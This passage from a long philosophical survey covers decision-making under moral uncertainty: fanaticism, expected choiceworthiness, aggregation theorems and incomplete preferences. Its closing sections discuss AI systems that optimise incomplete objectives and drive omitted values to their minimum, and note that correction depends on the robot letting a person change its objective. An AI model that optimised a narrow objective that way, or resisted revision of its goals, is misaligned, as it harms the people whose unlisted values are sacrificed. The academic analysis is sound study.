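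They suggest that absolute prohibitions might also be treated as bare rankings. A lie would always rank below acts that violate no prohibition, but it would make no sense to ask how much worse it is. This keeps infinite scores out of the calculation. It also allows other theories to outvote the prohibition. That is reasonable for someone who doubts the prohibition, but it discards the feature that an absolutist cares about most.

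### What would settle the question

The dispute between sceptics and defenders of a universal scale depends largely on whether the strength of a moral reason is a real quantity, as mass seems to be, or just a way of summarising a ranking. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it is a real quantity, but their argument assumes that there are moral facts and moral properties. They accept that someone who gives some credence to the other view may have to treat some theories as incomparable. Even if they were proved right, the trustees would still have to work out how the stakes of one theory compare with those of another.

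They may need only a rough comparison, because B wins whenever a point on theory 1 is worth between about 0.56 and 4.6 points on the other two theories. They would still have to defend those limits. Theories that share a value can often be compared that precisely, but it is hard to see what would support even a rough comparison between a utilitarian theory and a strict Kantian one.

Some positions don't need to compare stakes across theories, though Gustafsson's sequences of choices count against several of them. Externalists and followers of My Favourite Theory use only one theory at a time. My Favourite Option and the Borda count use only rankings, and Nash bargaining gives the same result however each theory's scores are rescaled. A convinced pluralist like Maria has to weigh welfare against justice, but within a single theory. Tarsney's stochastic dominance avoids only part of the comparison.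 The man who promised to paint Petunia's house needs one ranking that includes results from both of his moral hypotheses, though he doesn't need to know how large the gaps between the results are.

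## Can a small credence in an extreme theory decide everything?

Suppose the trustees have agreed on a shared scale, so that maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) again favours programme B. One of them then mentions a fourth theory, on which preventing disease is overwhelmingly important and nothing else about the programmes matters. On this theory A, the health campaign, scores 10,000 and the other two score 0. None of the trustees believes it, but they can't rule it out, so they give it a credence of 0.001 and multiply their other credences by 0.999:

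- Programme A: 0.999 × 4.5 + 0.001 × 10,000 ≈ 14.5
- Programme B: 0.999 × 7.4 + 0.001 × 0 ≈ 7.4
- Programme C: 0.999 × 6.0 + 0.001 × 0 ≈ 6.0

Now they should fund A. B would be the better choice again if their credence in theory 4 fell below about 0.0003, but a higher score for A could make up for that.

Under MEC, moral uncertainty can lead to extremism, although many people recommend it as a protection against extremism because someone who doubts her theory has a reason not to follow it to its limits. The trustees could have ignored theory 4 if they had been certain that it was false.

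### Fanaticism

A rule is *fanatical* if it lets an arbitrarily small probability of a large enough value decide a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this exactly by comparing a certain outcome with a gamble. The certain outcome has a finite value d. The gamble has a probability p of yielding a finite value v, and otherwise yields a neutral result. Under a fanatical rule, for any d and any p above zero, a person should prefer the gamble if v is high enough, and should prefer d, however bad, if v is low enough.

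Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is fanatical if choiceworthiness has no upper or lower limit. Lara Buchak's more cautious rule for risk is fanatical under the same condition, as long as it gives some weight to every increase in probability.

Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, first raised the problem for moral uncertainty. His approach gives weight to a theory's stakes as well as its probability. A person can therefore set nihilism aside, however likely she thinks it is, because no choice matters if it is true. But by the same reasoning, she may have to follow a very unlikely theory on which the stakes are enormous. Ross suggested that she could accept this conclusion, or that she was wrong to give such a theory more than an infinitesimal credence.

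MacAskill and colleagues reject both responses. They think it would be overconfident to have almost no credence in absolutist views, which Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe seem to have held. And accepting the conclusion doesn't help when the stakes are infinite. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a mildly harmful lie. He has 99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 1 per cent in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so MEC forbids the lie. But he should also have some tiny credence in a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options then have an expected value of minus infinity. If each also has some chance of being infinitely right, their expected values are undefined and MEC gives no recommendation.

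Their main reply is that ordinary risk raises the same difficulty, since nobody should completely rule out an infinitely good heaven for people who go to church. They expect the best solution for ordinary risk to work for moral theories too, though they admit that no wholly satisfactory one exists. This reply supports the parallel between moral and empirical uncertainty, but it leaves the trustees without a way to decide what to fund.

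They also suggest that Doug could compare the theories differently. On absolutism, avoiding a lie is infinitely more important than saving a life, but this could be because lives matter infinitely little rather than because lies matter infinitely much. Suppose he has some credence in a version of utilitarianism on which a lie is as bad as it is on absolutism, and saving the ten people is as good as 100 lies are bad. If a lie counts as a loss of 1, lying to save them gains 99 on this version and loses 1 on absolutism, so he should lie if his credence in this version is more than a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. This gives the sensible answer, but only because a small credence in another extreme view outweighs his credence in absolutism.

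A theory can also cause trouble if it implies that some options are incomparable. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, someone is 99.99 per cent sure of utilitarianism but has 0.01 per cent credence in a view on which different people's well-being is incomparable. She must either save a hundred lives or relieve a different person's headache. If she counts an option as better only when it wins on every way of filling in the missing comparisons, she gets no answer, because one way gives relieving the headache a trillion points. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by equalising the variance of the two theories' scores.

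### Large populations

Theory 4 is invented, but in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) find a similar problem among theories that philosophers defend. These include the total view and the average view from Hedden's example, applied here to everyone past, present and future.

Suppose we could add a person with a well-being of 10 to a population whose average is 50. On the total view this is an improvement of 10, however many people there are. On the average view it is a loss of 40 divided by the size of the new population, so the loss shrinks as the population grows. Someone with 1 per cent credence in the total view and 99 per cent in the average view, who gives a unit of total well-being the same weight as a unit of average well-being, should favour adding the person once the new population exceeds 396. If she gives a unit of average well-being a million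 times more weight, the total view still determines what she should do once the new population exceeds 396 million.

Greaves and Ord find the same pattern when people can reduce the risk of extinction or settle other planets. As the possible future population grows, more is at stake on the total view. On the rival theories they consider, either the difference in value between acting and not acting approaches zero, or acting is worse by an amount that stays below some limit. These rivals include "person-affecting" views, on which only people who already exist, or who will exist whatever we do, count morally.

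In their illustration, humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people born each century. The present generation could give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime well-being to lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. The sacrifice would be equivalent to losing 7 million lives, and it would save an expected 700 million future ones. The total view favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it, so a credence of about 1 per cent in the total view is enough to decide the matter. In their figures for settling 100,000 planets, the corresponding ratio is 100 million to one.

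The argument depends on several assumptions:

- It concerns the value of outcomes, not duties or rights.
- Each theory assigns cardinal values and ranks all outcomes without gaps or cycles.
- The value of an outcome doesn't depend on which outcome is actual.
- Stakes are comparable across theories, at an exchange rate that doesn't change as the population grows.

Greaves and Ord acknowledge that excluding theories with gaps is a fairly large restriction. The figures also depend on the assumption that the total and person-affecting views assign the same value to benefits to existing people. Under methods such as variance normalisation, the total view dominates less easily, and the result depends on the details.

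The total view does not always decide the outcome either. On critical-level theories, a new life improves the world only if its well-being exceeds some level, usually above zero. Someone with 40 per cent credence in the total view and 10 per cent in a theory with a critical level of 20 should act as if she had 50 per cent credence in a theory with a critical level of 4. If most future lives would fall below that level, a large population counts against settling space. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, adds that asymmetric views, which give more weight to preventing bad lives than to creating good ones, also have unbounded stakes. So MEC favours theories whose stakes grow without limit, but these can disagree about whether a huge future would be good.

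Greaves and Ord ask whether such results discredit MEC. People sensibly insure their homes even though the chance of making a claim is below 1 per cent. But in Nick Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use secret powers to repay you with any finite reward you name. Handing over the wallet seems absurd, even though a large enough reward would give the deal a positive expected value.

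Greaves and Ord think the extinction case is more like insurance than Pascal's mugging, because an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1 per cent credence in the total view or its relatives. But MEC also has a consequence closer to the mugging. For any world of very happy people, it ranks some vast population whose lives are barely above a person's effective critical level higher, however low her credence in these theories. Greaves and Ord think this justifies at most a limited change to MEC for extreme cases, though they don't consider it unreasonable to reject MEC because of its results in more realistic cases.

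### Limiting the influence of extreme theories

The trustees could ignore any theory with a credence below, say, 1 in 500, but they would have to explain why they chose that threshold. The rule would also let them divide theory 1 into 400 versions, each with a credence of about 0.001, and ignore them all. And if two programmes differed only in that one did much better on theory 4, the trustees would have no reason to prefer that one.

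The Stanford entry adds that small risks accumulate. Someone who ignores a 1 in 1,000 chance of death on 1,000 separate occasions accepts about a 63 per cent chance of dying. This objection is weaker for a single moral theory, since theory 4 doesn't become more likely each time the trustees make a grant. But if they ignored a hundred such theories, they would ignore a tenth of their credence.

Another response is to limit how much value an outcome can have. Suppose saving n lives is worth 100n/(n + 1,000), which approaches 100 but never reaches it. Saving 100,000 lives is then worth just over 99, so a 50 per cent chance of saving 100,000 people beats a 49.5 per cent chance of saving any number, even everyone on Earth. If value also has a lower limit, the same reasoning leads to extreme recklessness near it. A limit also makes the value of a rescue depend on how many people someone has already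 saved, although the next person's life seems to matter just as much.

Limiting the scores doesn't necessarily help the trustees, either. Theory 4's scores could already have a limit of 10,000, and A would still win. A limit of 100 on every theory's scores would make B win again, but to justify that limit, the trustees would have to decide how much can be at stake on each theory.

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, look for a better method of combining the scores. They have in mind a robot that acts for a society and whose credences represent how many people support each theory, so fanaticism would let a tiny minority overrule everyone else. They call a method k-fanatical if, for any initial set of theories and options, it is possible to add theories with a total credence of at most k that determine the whole ranking against the others.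 They prove that MEC is k-fanatical for every k between 0 and 0.5. Maximin, which chooses the option with the highest minimum score across theories, is also k-fanatical for all these values.

Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives. A *trimmed mean* drops the theories that give an option its highest and lowest scores, up to a chosen amount of credence at each end, and then adds up the rest as MEC does. If the trustees trim 1 per cent, theory 4 disappears and B wins. But a theory with a credence of 0.016 escapes trimming, although if the trustees split it into two equal versions, one could be trimmed away. The *highest median* ranks each option by its middle score, weighted by credence. Theories with a total credence below one half can't control the result, but a theory with more than half the credence always does, however much is at stake according to the others. Szabo and colleagues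 therefore suspect that moderate trimming is the best compromise.

Another approach adjusts credences to the situation. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) suggest giving utilitarian evaluations less weight when consequences are hard to predict, though not as a solution to fanaticism. If the adjustment differs between options, MEC can choose an option that every theory ranks below another. Suppose X scores 10 and 2 on two theories, and Y scores 9 and 1. If the credences are 0.2 and 0.8 when evaluating X, but 0.8 and 0.2 when evaluating Y, X gets 3.6 and Y gets 7.4. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a statistical paradox and not necessarily a fault, but the trustees would have trouble defending Y.

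Variance normalisation and bargaining also limit theory 4's influence. Nash bargaining, with the worst score on each theory as the disagreement point, gives B about a 99.8 per cent chance and A about 0.2 per cent. These chances stay the same if theory 4's score for A rises from 10,000 to 10 trillion. This insensitivity prevents an extreme score from deciding the outcome, but it is also a drawback, because if the trustees believed that so much might be at stake, it would be odd for the amount to make no difference.

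### Why fanaticism may be right

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have examined how hard it is to avoid being led to fanaticism by small steps. Suppose we can save one life for certain, and that lowering the probability of success by 1 per cent is always worth it if the number of lives grows tenfold. After 1,000 steps, the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 23,000. If each step is an improvement, the last gamble is better than the certain rescue. To block the argument, someone must say that at some step even an enormous increase in lives wouldn't justify slightly more risk, as happened with the limit of 100.

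Hayden Wilkinson also appeals to *separability*, as do Beckstead and Thomas. On this view, an option that is better for some groups of people and equally good for everyone else should be better overall. A limit on value violates such principles, because it can make the choice between two rescue plans depend on how many people are flourishing in a distant galaxy that neither plan affects.

The Stanford entry gives a simpler version. Suppose we can either give a benefit of 1 to one person chosen at random from 1,000, or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving all of them a benefit of 1.1. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way, but the gamble offers a larger benefit. So the gamble seems better, although it will probably help nobody. The argument works for any number of people. It assumes that what is better for each person's prospects is better overall, that choosing the beneficiary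 at random doesn't change the value of helping, and that "better than" is transitive. By itself, the argument supports only a weak form of fanaticism, which is compatible with maximising expected average welfare within limits.

These arguments concern uncertainty about who will benefit, not about which theory is true. Someone could accept them and still refuse to let an unlikely moral theory dominate, but she would need to explain why the two kinds of uncertainty require different rules.

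### Prospects better than all their outcomes

Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs argue the other side. A ticket could have a 1/2 chance of a value of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value has no limit, although every possible result is finite. Someone who maximises expected value must therefore prefer the ticket to each of its possible results.

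Suppose she holds such a ticket and trades it for another just like it plus a small bonus. Once she sees the second ticket's result, she would give up that ticket and the bonus, and pay a fee, to get her first ticket back. She ends up with what she had at the start, minus the fee. She could have avoided this by not looking at the result, so she would pay not to see it.

Moral theories can produce the same pattern. On a universal scale, someone might have a credence of 1/2 in a version of utilitarianism with stakes of 2, 1/4 in a version with stakes of 4, and so on. She could avoid this by reducing her credence faster than the stakes rise, but her need to do so isn't evidence against the more extreme versions.

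Each side shows that its opponents must give up an attractive principle, so neither argument is decisive. Rejecting fanaticism wouldn't settle Greaves and Ord's extinction case, because a rule that ignores one-in-a-billion chances can still give full weight to a 1 per cent credence.

### Which positions are exposed

Adding theory 4 affects the trustees' choice under some rules but not others:

| Rule | Without theory 4 | With theory 4 |
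|---|---|---|
| MEC on a shared scale | B | A |
| Maximin | B | Three-way tie |
| MEC with variance normalisation | B | B |
| Trimmed mean, at 1 per cent | B | B |
| Nash bargaining from the worst scores | B | B, with a 99.8% chance |
| Highest median | C | C |
| My Favourite Option | C | C |
| Borda count | C | C |
| My Favourite Theory | A | A |

The rules that prevent theory 4 from deciding the outcome still lead to different choices about which programme to fund. Christian Tarsney's stochastic dominance also prevents theory 4 from deciding, but only because it does not rank A against B.

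Someone who commits to one moral theory can ignore unlikely rival theories, but unlikely factual claims can still decide what she should do. A total utilitarian who maximises expected welfare can dismiss theory 4 and still have to give Pascal's mugger her wallet if he promises to create enough happy people. An externalist has the same problem if total utilitarianism is true. Maria, the pluralist, has it too if she puts no limit on how much welfare can contribute to her overall score.

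## Must a consistent agent maximise one function?

The Borda count, the trimmed mean and Nash bargaining all stop theory 4 from dominating the trustees' decision. Defenders of a single objective reply that anyone who chooses consistently acts as if she were maximising one function, so every alternative either reduces to a single objective or is incoherent. Their argument rests on two theorems, one about a single agent's preferences and one about compromises between several agents.

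### The expected utility theorem

The first theorem goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book on games. It concerns an agent who ranks lotteries, which lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, lists its four axioms. Informally, they are:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or ranks them as equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if she ranks a first lottery at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, she ranks the first at least as high as the third.
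- *Independence*: if she prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with a third.
- *Continuity*: if she prefers a first lottery to a second and the second to a third, then some mixture of the first and third is better than the second, and some other mixture is worse.

Independence is the least familiar of these. Suppose a trustee prefers programme B to programme C, and there is a 30 per cent chance that a regulator will block whichever grant she applies for. Independence implies that she should still apply to fund B, because the chance of being blocked is the same for both.

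If an agent obeys all four axioms, there is a function that gives each outcome a number, called its utility, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of the function are arbitrary.

A mathematician could construct the function from the preferences of an agent who has never thought about numbers, so the theorem doesn't show that the function existed before the preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats the existence of a utility function as a mathematical claim about the structure of permissible choices, with no further metaphysical commitment.

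Utility need not measure goodness either. A total utilitarian might have to choose between a total welfare of 100 for certain and an even chance of 225 or 0. The gamble has the higher expected welfare, 112.5. But if her utility function is the square root of total welfare, the certain result has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of 7.5, so she chooses the certain result. She obeys every axiom and always prefers more welfare to less, yet she doesn't maximise expected welfare. A deontologist can obey the axioms too, because the description of an outcome can include who did what. Her utility function might give a very low number to any outcome in which she herself has broken a promise.

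The theorem also allows for more than one basic value. Maria weighs welfare, priority to the worst off and justice, and her weighted total is a single function of three values. But the axioms do rule out some forms of pluralism. Pluralists who think some options are incomparable reject completeness, and those who think one value trumps another reject continuity.

### From people to theories

John Harsanyi published the second theorem in 1955. Gustafsson explains in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that it depends crucially on uncertainty about the results of our choices. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences obey the axioms, that society's ranking obeys them too, and that society follows the Pareto principle, preferring any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. Given these assumptions, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.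 If society also treats everyone impartially, the result is a form of utilitarianism.

The same reasoning applies if we replace the people with moral theories. In the earlier example, a person with equal credence in two theories can choose an option that scores 10 on the first and 1 on the second, one that scores 1 and 10, or a compromise that scores 5 on both. She could also toss a fair coin between the two extreme options. The toss has an expected score of 5.5 on each theory, so if she respects unanimity, she must rank it above the compromise. By the axioms, a mixture of two options can't be better than both, so at least one of the extreme options must be better than the compromise.

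She could choose the compromise and obey all four axioms if she valued each outcome at its lower score. The toss would then be worth 1 and the compromise 5. But she would reject the toss even though it is the better option according to both theories.

Riedener's *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (2020) proves a version of this result for theories of the good. If the theories and the overall ranking all obey the axioms, and the overall ranking respects unanimity among the theories, then that ranking maximises expected moral value. This supports maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), at least for uncertainty about the good. It also counts against committing to one theory. Under Riedener's Pareto condition, every theory with positive probability must have some weight, because it determines the overall ranking of two options when all the other theories are indifferent between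 them.

A follower of My Favourite Theory might therefore consult her second theory whenever her favourite is indifferent, but she would then break another axiom. Suppose one vaccine protects people and cattle, and another protects only people. On her favourite theory, only people count, and on her second, only cattle do. She ranks the first vaccine above the second, and the second above no vaccine. But if choosing the first vaccine carried any chance of getting no vaccine, even one in a billion, she would choose the second, because it would be better on her favourite theory. She therefore prefers the second vaccine to every gamble between the first vaccine and no vaccine, which violates continuity.

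### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights. If the trustees multiplied theory 1's scores by 0.40, their ranking of the programmes wouldn't show whether that weight came from a credence of 0.40 at normal stakes or 0.20 at double stakes.

To separate the two, Riedener assumes that the overall ranking also covers very strange options. In his example, a demon who knows the true theory builds a button that benefits an animal if one theory is true and a human if another is. The ranking must also compare options under which the theories have different probabilities, though nobody could face such a choice. Riedener thinks these comparisons make sense because the options are conceivable. He then uses the ranking to define what it means for more to be at stake on one theory than on another.

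This definition gives the trustees little practical help. They wanted an exchange rate so that they could rank B against C, but Riedener derives the rate from a ranking they would already need to have. Still, the theorem challenges people who say that stakes can't be compared across theories. If they want to respect unanimity, they have to say which axiom they reject.

They might answer that the theories themselves don't obey the axioms. The theorem doesn't cover a theory on which some goods are incomparable, or one on which no amount of good can justify breaking an absolute prohibition.

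### Which axiom each compromise breaks

The Stanford entry states the expected utility theorem in terms of permissible choices, with somewhat different axioms. One is *contraction consistency*: an option that is permissible in a larger set stays permissible in any smaller set that contains it. With this added to the list, each of the main rivals to MEC gives up something:

| Rule | What it gives up | How |
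|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory, ignoring ties | Unanimity | It ignores every other theory when the favourite is indifferent |
| My Favourite Theory, consulting other theories in ties | Continuity | It can forbid any risk, however small, for the sake of a tie-break |
| My Favourite Option | Transitivity | It can rank three options in a circle |
| Borda count | Contraction consistency | The radio campaign wins among five options but loses to C once posters and leaflets are withdrawn |
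| Nash bargaining | Independence | It can prefer a lottery to each of its possible results |

The last violation can make a person's choices conflict over time. Suppose she has equal credence in theories P and Q, failing to agree is worth 0 on both, and she must pick one of two grants outright. A steady grant is worth 4.2 on P and 1 on Q, whatever the weather. A variable grant is worth 4 on P and 1 on Q if there is a drought, and 1 on P and 4 on Q if there isn't. If the chance of drought is 50%, the variable grant has an expected score of 2.5 on each theory, so its value under the Nash formula is also 2.5. The steady grant's value is the square root of 4.2, or about 2.05, so she chooses the variable one. But once she knows the weather, the variable grant's value is only 2, whether or not there is a drought, so she knows in advance that she will wish she had chosen the steady grant.

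Greaves doesn't find it obvious that violating independence is an objection to Nash bargaining. Society may have good reason to violate it when the parties are people. If two patients need the same kidney equally badly, tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving it to one of them, even though the two possible results are equally good. Peter Diamond used this kind of reasoning against Harsanyi in 1967. The reasoning doesn't carry over easily to moral uncertainty. The coin toss gives each patient a fair chance, but nobody wrongs a moral theory by never acting on it, so independence is harder to reject for a person divided between theories.

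### When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Suppose Ann and Clara could replace their rota with a director who would choose all the grants. The rota is worth 6 to each of them. Each is 90 per cent sure that the director shares her own priorities, in which case the director's choices would be worth 10 to her and 0 to the other. Both therefore expect 9 from the director and want to appoint him or her. But anyone who gives their interests equal weight and uses a single set of probabilities must oppose the appointment, because the two expected values add up to 10 whatever those probabilities are, compared with 12 under the rota.

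A compromise could still agree with both women if it gave nearly all the weight to one of them and used her opinion of the director. Mongin (1995) proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that the difficulty is general. Under a weak form of the Pareto principle and some technical assumptions, the only rules that give the group a consistent ranking are dictatorial, meaning the ranking always follows one member's. Under a stronger form of the principle, no rule works unless the members share probabilities or utilities. Mongin later noted that some writers had responded by giving up the Pareto principle and others by giving up the requirement that the group be a standard rational agent.

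Mongin (2017) favours weakening the Pareto principle. Ann and Clara agree about the appointment only because they disagree about both the director and the good. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and thinks a group has no duty to respect it. One repair would apply the principle only where people agree on the probabilities, but *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes a remaining problem, "complementary ignorance". Ann and Clara might agree on every probability after each reading a different confidential report on the director. Each report might be reassuring by itself, yet the two together might show that the appointment would be a disaster.

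Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, takes the opposite approach and keeps unanimity. He considers two parties who build a machine to act for both of them, such as two countries that share a powerful AI system. He asks which policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better in one party's view without being worse in the other's. He proves that a machine following such a policy must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must shift weight over time towards whichever party better predicts what the machine observes.

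*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always divides the cake equally, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

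A robot that gave Alice and Bob fixed, equal weights would divide the cake whatever its colour, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Critch's robot starts with equal weights but multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot sees. When a red cake arrives, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice everything now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and dividing the cake scores 0.50 × 20 = 10. Critch also proves that, for any robot with fixed weights, at least one person would judge it worse than this one.

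The robot still maximises a single weighted sum, but only when it evaluates its whole policy in advance. Its weights change the way a person's credences do when she gets new evidence. Critch suggests that someone who made decisions this way might feel, as her priorities shifted, that she was discovering the answer to a moral question.

The cake example is also a case of spurious unanimity, since Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27. Whether that matters depends on who is deciding. If Alice and Bob commission the robot themselves, nobody else is in a good position to forbid their bet, but a government that can tell who is mistaken has less reason to defer to them. Critch says Pareto optimality isn't enough for a fair agreement, because a machine that served only Alice would also be Pareto optimal. The parties might also misreport their beliefs to gain influence.

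### Incomplete preferences

Many pluralists reject the completeness axiom, and a compromise doesn't need it. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extend Harsanyi's result to people and societies that leave some options unranked. Society then has a range of weights instead of a single set. The trustee who gave welfare a weight between 20 and 60 per cent was already reasoning this way.

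Critics reply that an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited. Let X be the career in law, X+ the same career with an extra £500 a year, and Y the career in music. The agent prefers X+ to X but has no preference between Y and either of them. She starts with an offer of X+. If she is offered Y in exchange, she may accept, because she doesn't prefer X+ to Y. If she is then offered X in exchange for Y, she may accept again, because she doesn't prefer Y to X. She ends up with X and has lost £500 a year for nothing.

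Gustafsson has defended an argument of this kind for completeness. It is weaker than the value pump against My Favourite Option because the person's preferences only permit the exchanges, whereas in that case her ranking required her to make every one. But it seems odd that a rational person could lose money without making a mistake at any step.

She can protect herself by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already passed up. If she has turned down X+, she must refuse X and keep Y. Sami Petersen set out a formal rule of this kind in 2023 to show that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses. Elliott Thornley has argued more broadly that no theorem shows that an agent can be exploited merely because she doesn't maximise expected utility.

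Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still available. Suppose two people both have Y and can exchange it for X, but only one has turned down X+. Under the protective rule, the person who turned down X+ must refuse the exchange while the other may accept it, although they now face the same choice. Someone who accepts Gustafsson's principle will find this irrational.

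The principle does no harm to a person with complete and consistent preferences, since she can ignore the past and still avoid the loss. But it exposes someone with incomplete preferences to exploitation, which gives her a reason to reject it that the critic doesn't share. The argument therefore can't establish completeness without more support for the principle. The protective rule does have a practical drawback, because she must remember what she has turned down. A foundation whose trustees change every few years, for example, would need to keep records of the options it had rejected.

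The rule stops her from ending up with X without settling whether law is better than music. After turning down X+, she treats Y as if it were better than X, which may make her ranking look complete again, but she would have followed the rule equally well by keeping X+ at the start.

### One reward or several

Machine-learning researchers have had a similar dispute. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to collect as much reward as it can. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a single reward could be enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception and language. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single number is not enough. They argued for giving an agent a separate reward for each objective, and thought relying on one number created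 unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A program might become very capable by maximising one number even if that number poorly represents what people want. Neither theorem rules this out, since a bad objective can satisfy every axiom.

However, separate rewards don't remove the need to choose. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that multi-objective methods only postpone the weighing of values. His example is a system that moderates online content and must balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Its designers can keep these objectives apart and list the Pareto-optimal policies, but the system has to follow one of those policies. Spizzirri argues that it must then use an implicit weighting, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a person every time, which is impractical at scale.

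Critch's mathematics partly supports this. If a system can choose between policies at random, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. If it can't, some reasonable choices don't maximise any such sum. The compromise that scored 5 on both theories is an example, because one of the extreme options has a higher weighted sum whatever the weights.

Even where a hidden weighting exists, it may be very imprecise. If the trustees keep the ratio between priority and justice fixed, choosing programme B shows only that their weight for welfare lies between about 27 and 76 per cent. It doesn't show that they had an exact figure in mind, or that they must use the same one next year. Spizzirri goes further, concluding that there are no correct weights because basic values have no common measure. His argument depends on his reading of Berlin, and philosophers such as Chang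 think values without a common unit can still be compared.

Suppose the trustees fund B this year and C next year, although the options and the facts are the same. No fixed weighting strictly favours both choices. A defender of the single function can reply that the trustees value giving each cause a turn, and can include the previous year's grant in the description of each outcome so that some function fits both choices. But if descriptions can include the whole history of a choice, some function will fit almost any behaviour, and saying that the trustees maximise one is no criticism of them. If descriptions can't include history, requiring agents to maximise one function does rule out some behaviour, but the trustees can reasonably deny that consistency imposes this requirement.

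## What hard optimisation does to values left out of the objective

An agent can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory and still maximise a function that leaves out something important. The omission may do little harm if the agent is weak. The practical case against a single objective is that the harm can grow as the agent gets better at pursuing it.

### Three goods and one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early mathematical version of this argument. In its model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but the features compete for limited resources. She gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher. If this process reaches a final state, every feature missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible level, because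 otherwise the robot could reduce one of them further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

In a small example of how this can go wrong, health, knowledge and beauty share a budget of 9 units. Each starts at 1, leaving 6 to allocate. The true value of a state is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so an extra unit of a good adds less value the more of it there already is. The starting state has a value of 0, and the best split, 3 units of each, has a value of 3.30.

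Now suppose the designers forget beauty. The robot first divides the unspent units between health and knowledge, and then takes resources away from beauty until it reaches a floor of 0.01:

| Beauty | Health and knowledge, each | Robot's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 2.89 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 4.45 | 2.99 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 4.495 | 3.01 | −1.60 |

At first the robot does a lot of good. But cutting beauty from 1 to 0.01 adds less than a quarter of a point to its score and lowers the true value by more than 4 points, leaving things worse than if nobody had switched the robot on. With a floor of 0.001, the true value would be −3.90, and lowering the floor further could reduce it without limit.

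Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that unlimited harm is guaranteed only under two conditions. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme state of the world must be either impossible or bad overall, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. In the example, if a law kept beauty from falling below 0.1, the second condition would fail and the robot would still do more good than harm.

Optimising for only some goods can lower total value even when none of the goods has diminishing value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system recommends content, and its true value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four amounts can't add up to more than 100, so each becomes harder to raise as it grows. Suppose they start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. If the amounts can fall to 0, a system that maximises only the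 first two will raise each to about 7.1 and cut the other two to 0, lowering the total to about 14.1.

One remedy is to make the robot leave everything outside its objective unchanged. In the example with three goods, it would then stop at a true value of 2.77. This is hard in practice because designers who forgot beauty can't easily tell the robot to leave it alone. Another remedy is to revise the objective as the robot works. Once health and knowledge had reached 4 each, the person could tell it to hold knowledge fixed and divide the other 5 units between health and beauty, which would raise the true value to 3.22. If she kept doing this with whichever two goods were furthest apart, she would approach the best split. She could do this only if the robot let her change its objective and worked slowly enough for her to react.

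None of this is an objection to maximising a single function as such, because the sum of all three logarithms is also a single function, and maximising it gives the best result. A pluralist who listed only health and knowledge would make the same mistake as the designers.

### How much protection doubt provides

Suppose the designers remember beauty but think there is only a 10 per cent chance that it matters. If the robot maximises expected choiceworthiness, it gives the logarithm of beauty a weight of 0.1. It then spends about 4.29 units each on health and knowledge and 0.43 on beauty. If beauty does matter, the result is worth 2.06, compared with −1.60 when beauty is left out of the objective. If it doesn't, the result is worth 2.91 instead of 3.01. Including beauty therefore risks losing 0.10 for a chance to gain 3.66, which raises expected value even at a credence of 10 per cent.

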